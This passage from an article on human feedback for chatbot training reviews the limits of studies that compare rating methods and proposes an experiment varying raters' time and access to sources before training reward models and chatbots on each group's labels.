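| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against the final revision | 1612 |
| Each version against the next | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points means that the model trained on successive revisions would beat the one trained on simple choices about 73 per cent of the time. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. Training on every step of the revision brought no significant gain over using only the first and last versions.

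Detailed feedback therefore produced a chatbot that people liked better, with almost no extra rating time. But the models learned from different texts as well as different judgements, because only the highlighted passages led to revised answers. The raters' simple choices also appear to come from the same sessions as the highlighting, so neither set of labels was made quickly. Finally, the test measured which answers the judges preferred, not whether those answers were more accurate.

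The simulated shop study compared the effects of two kinds of feedback more directly and measured a real benefit to the customer, but its training labels came from a language model. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test of CriticGPT would compare chatbots trained on ratings made with and without its help. They judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training.

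None of these studies had people rate the same answers under different time limits, trained a chatbot on each set of labels and compared the chatbots' accuracy. Researchers could do this with questions that have known answers, using pairs that include polished mistakes like answer A to the clock question. They would assign raters at random to one of four conditions:

- one minute per pair, without sources
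- ten minutes per pair, without sources
- ten minutes per pair, with sources
- one minute per pair, after learning the correct answer

Comparing the two groups without sources would isolate the effect of time, and comparing the two groups with ten minutes would show what sources add. The raters who learned the answer in advance would show whether a quick rating is good enough when the rater already knows the relevant facts.

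The researchers would then train a separate reward model and chatbot on each group's labels, starting from the same model and using the same optimisation pressure. They would need to compare the methods once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal hours of rating, because a method that gives better results per label may give worse results on a fixed budget. Several training runs per condition would show how much the results vary by chance.

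The researchers would judge the finished chatbots by how many of their answers were correct and how often new raters accepted wrong ones. If ten minutes without sources produced no more correct answers than one minute, developers would do better to pay for sources than for time alone. If the slower labels improved accuracy, the runs with equal hours would show whether the improvement was worth having fewer labels.
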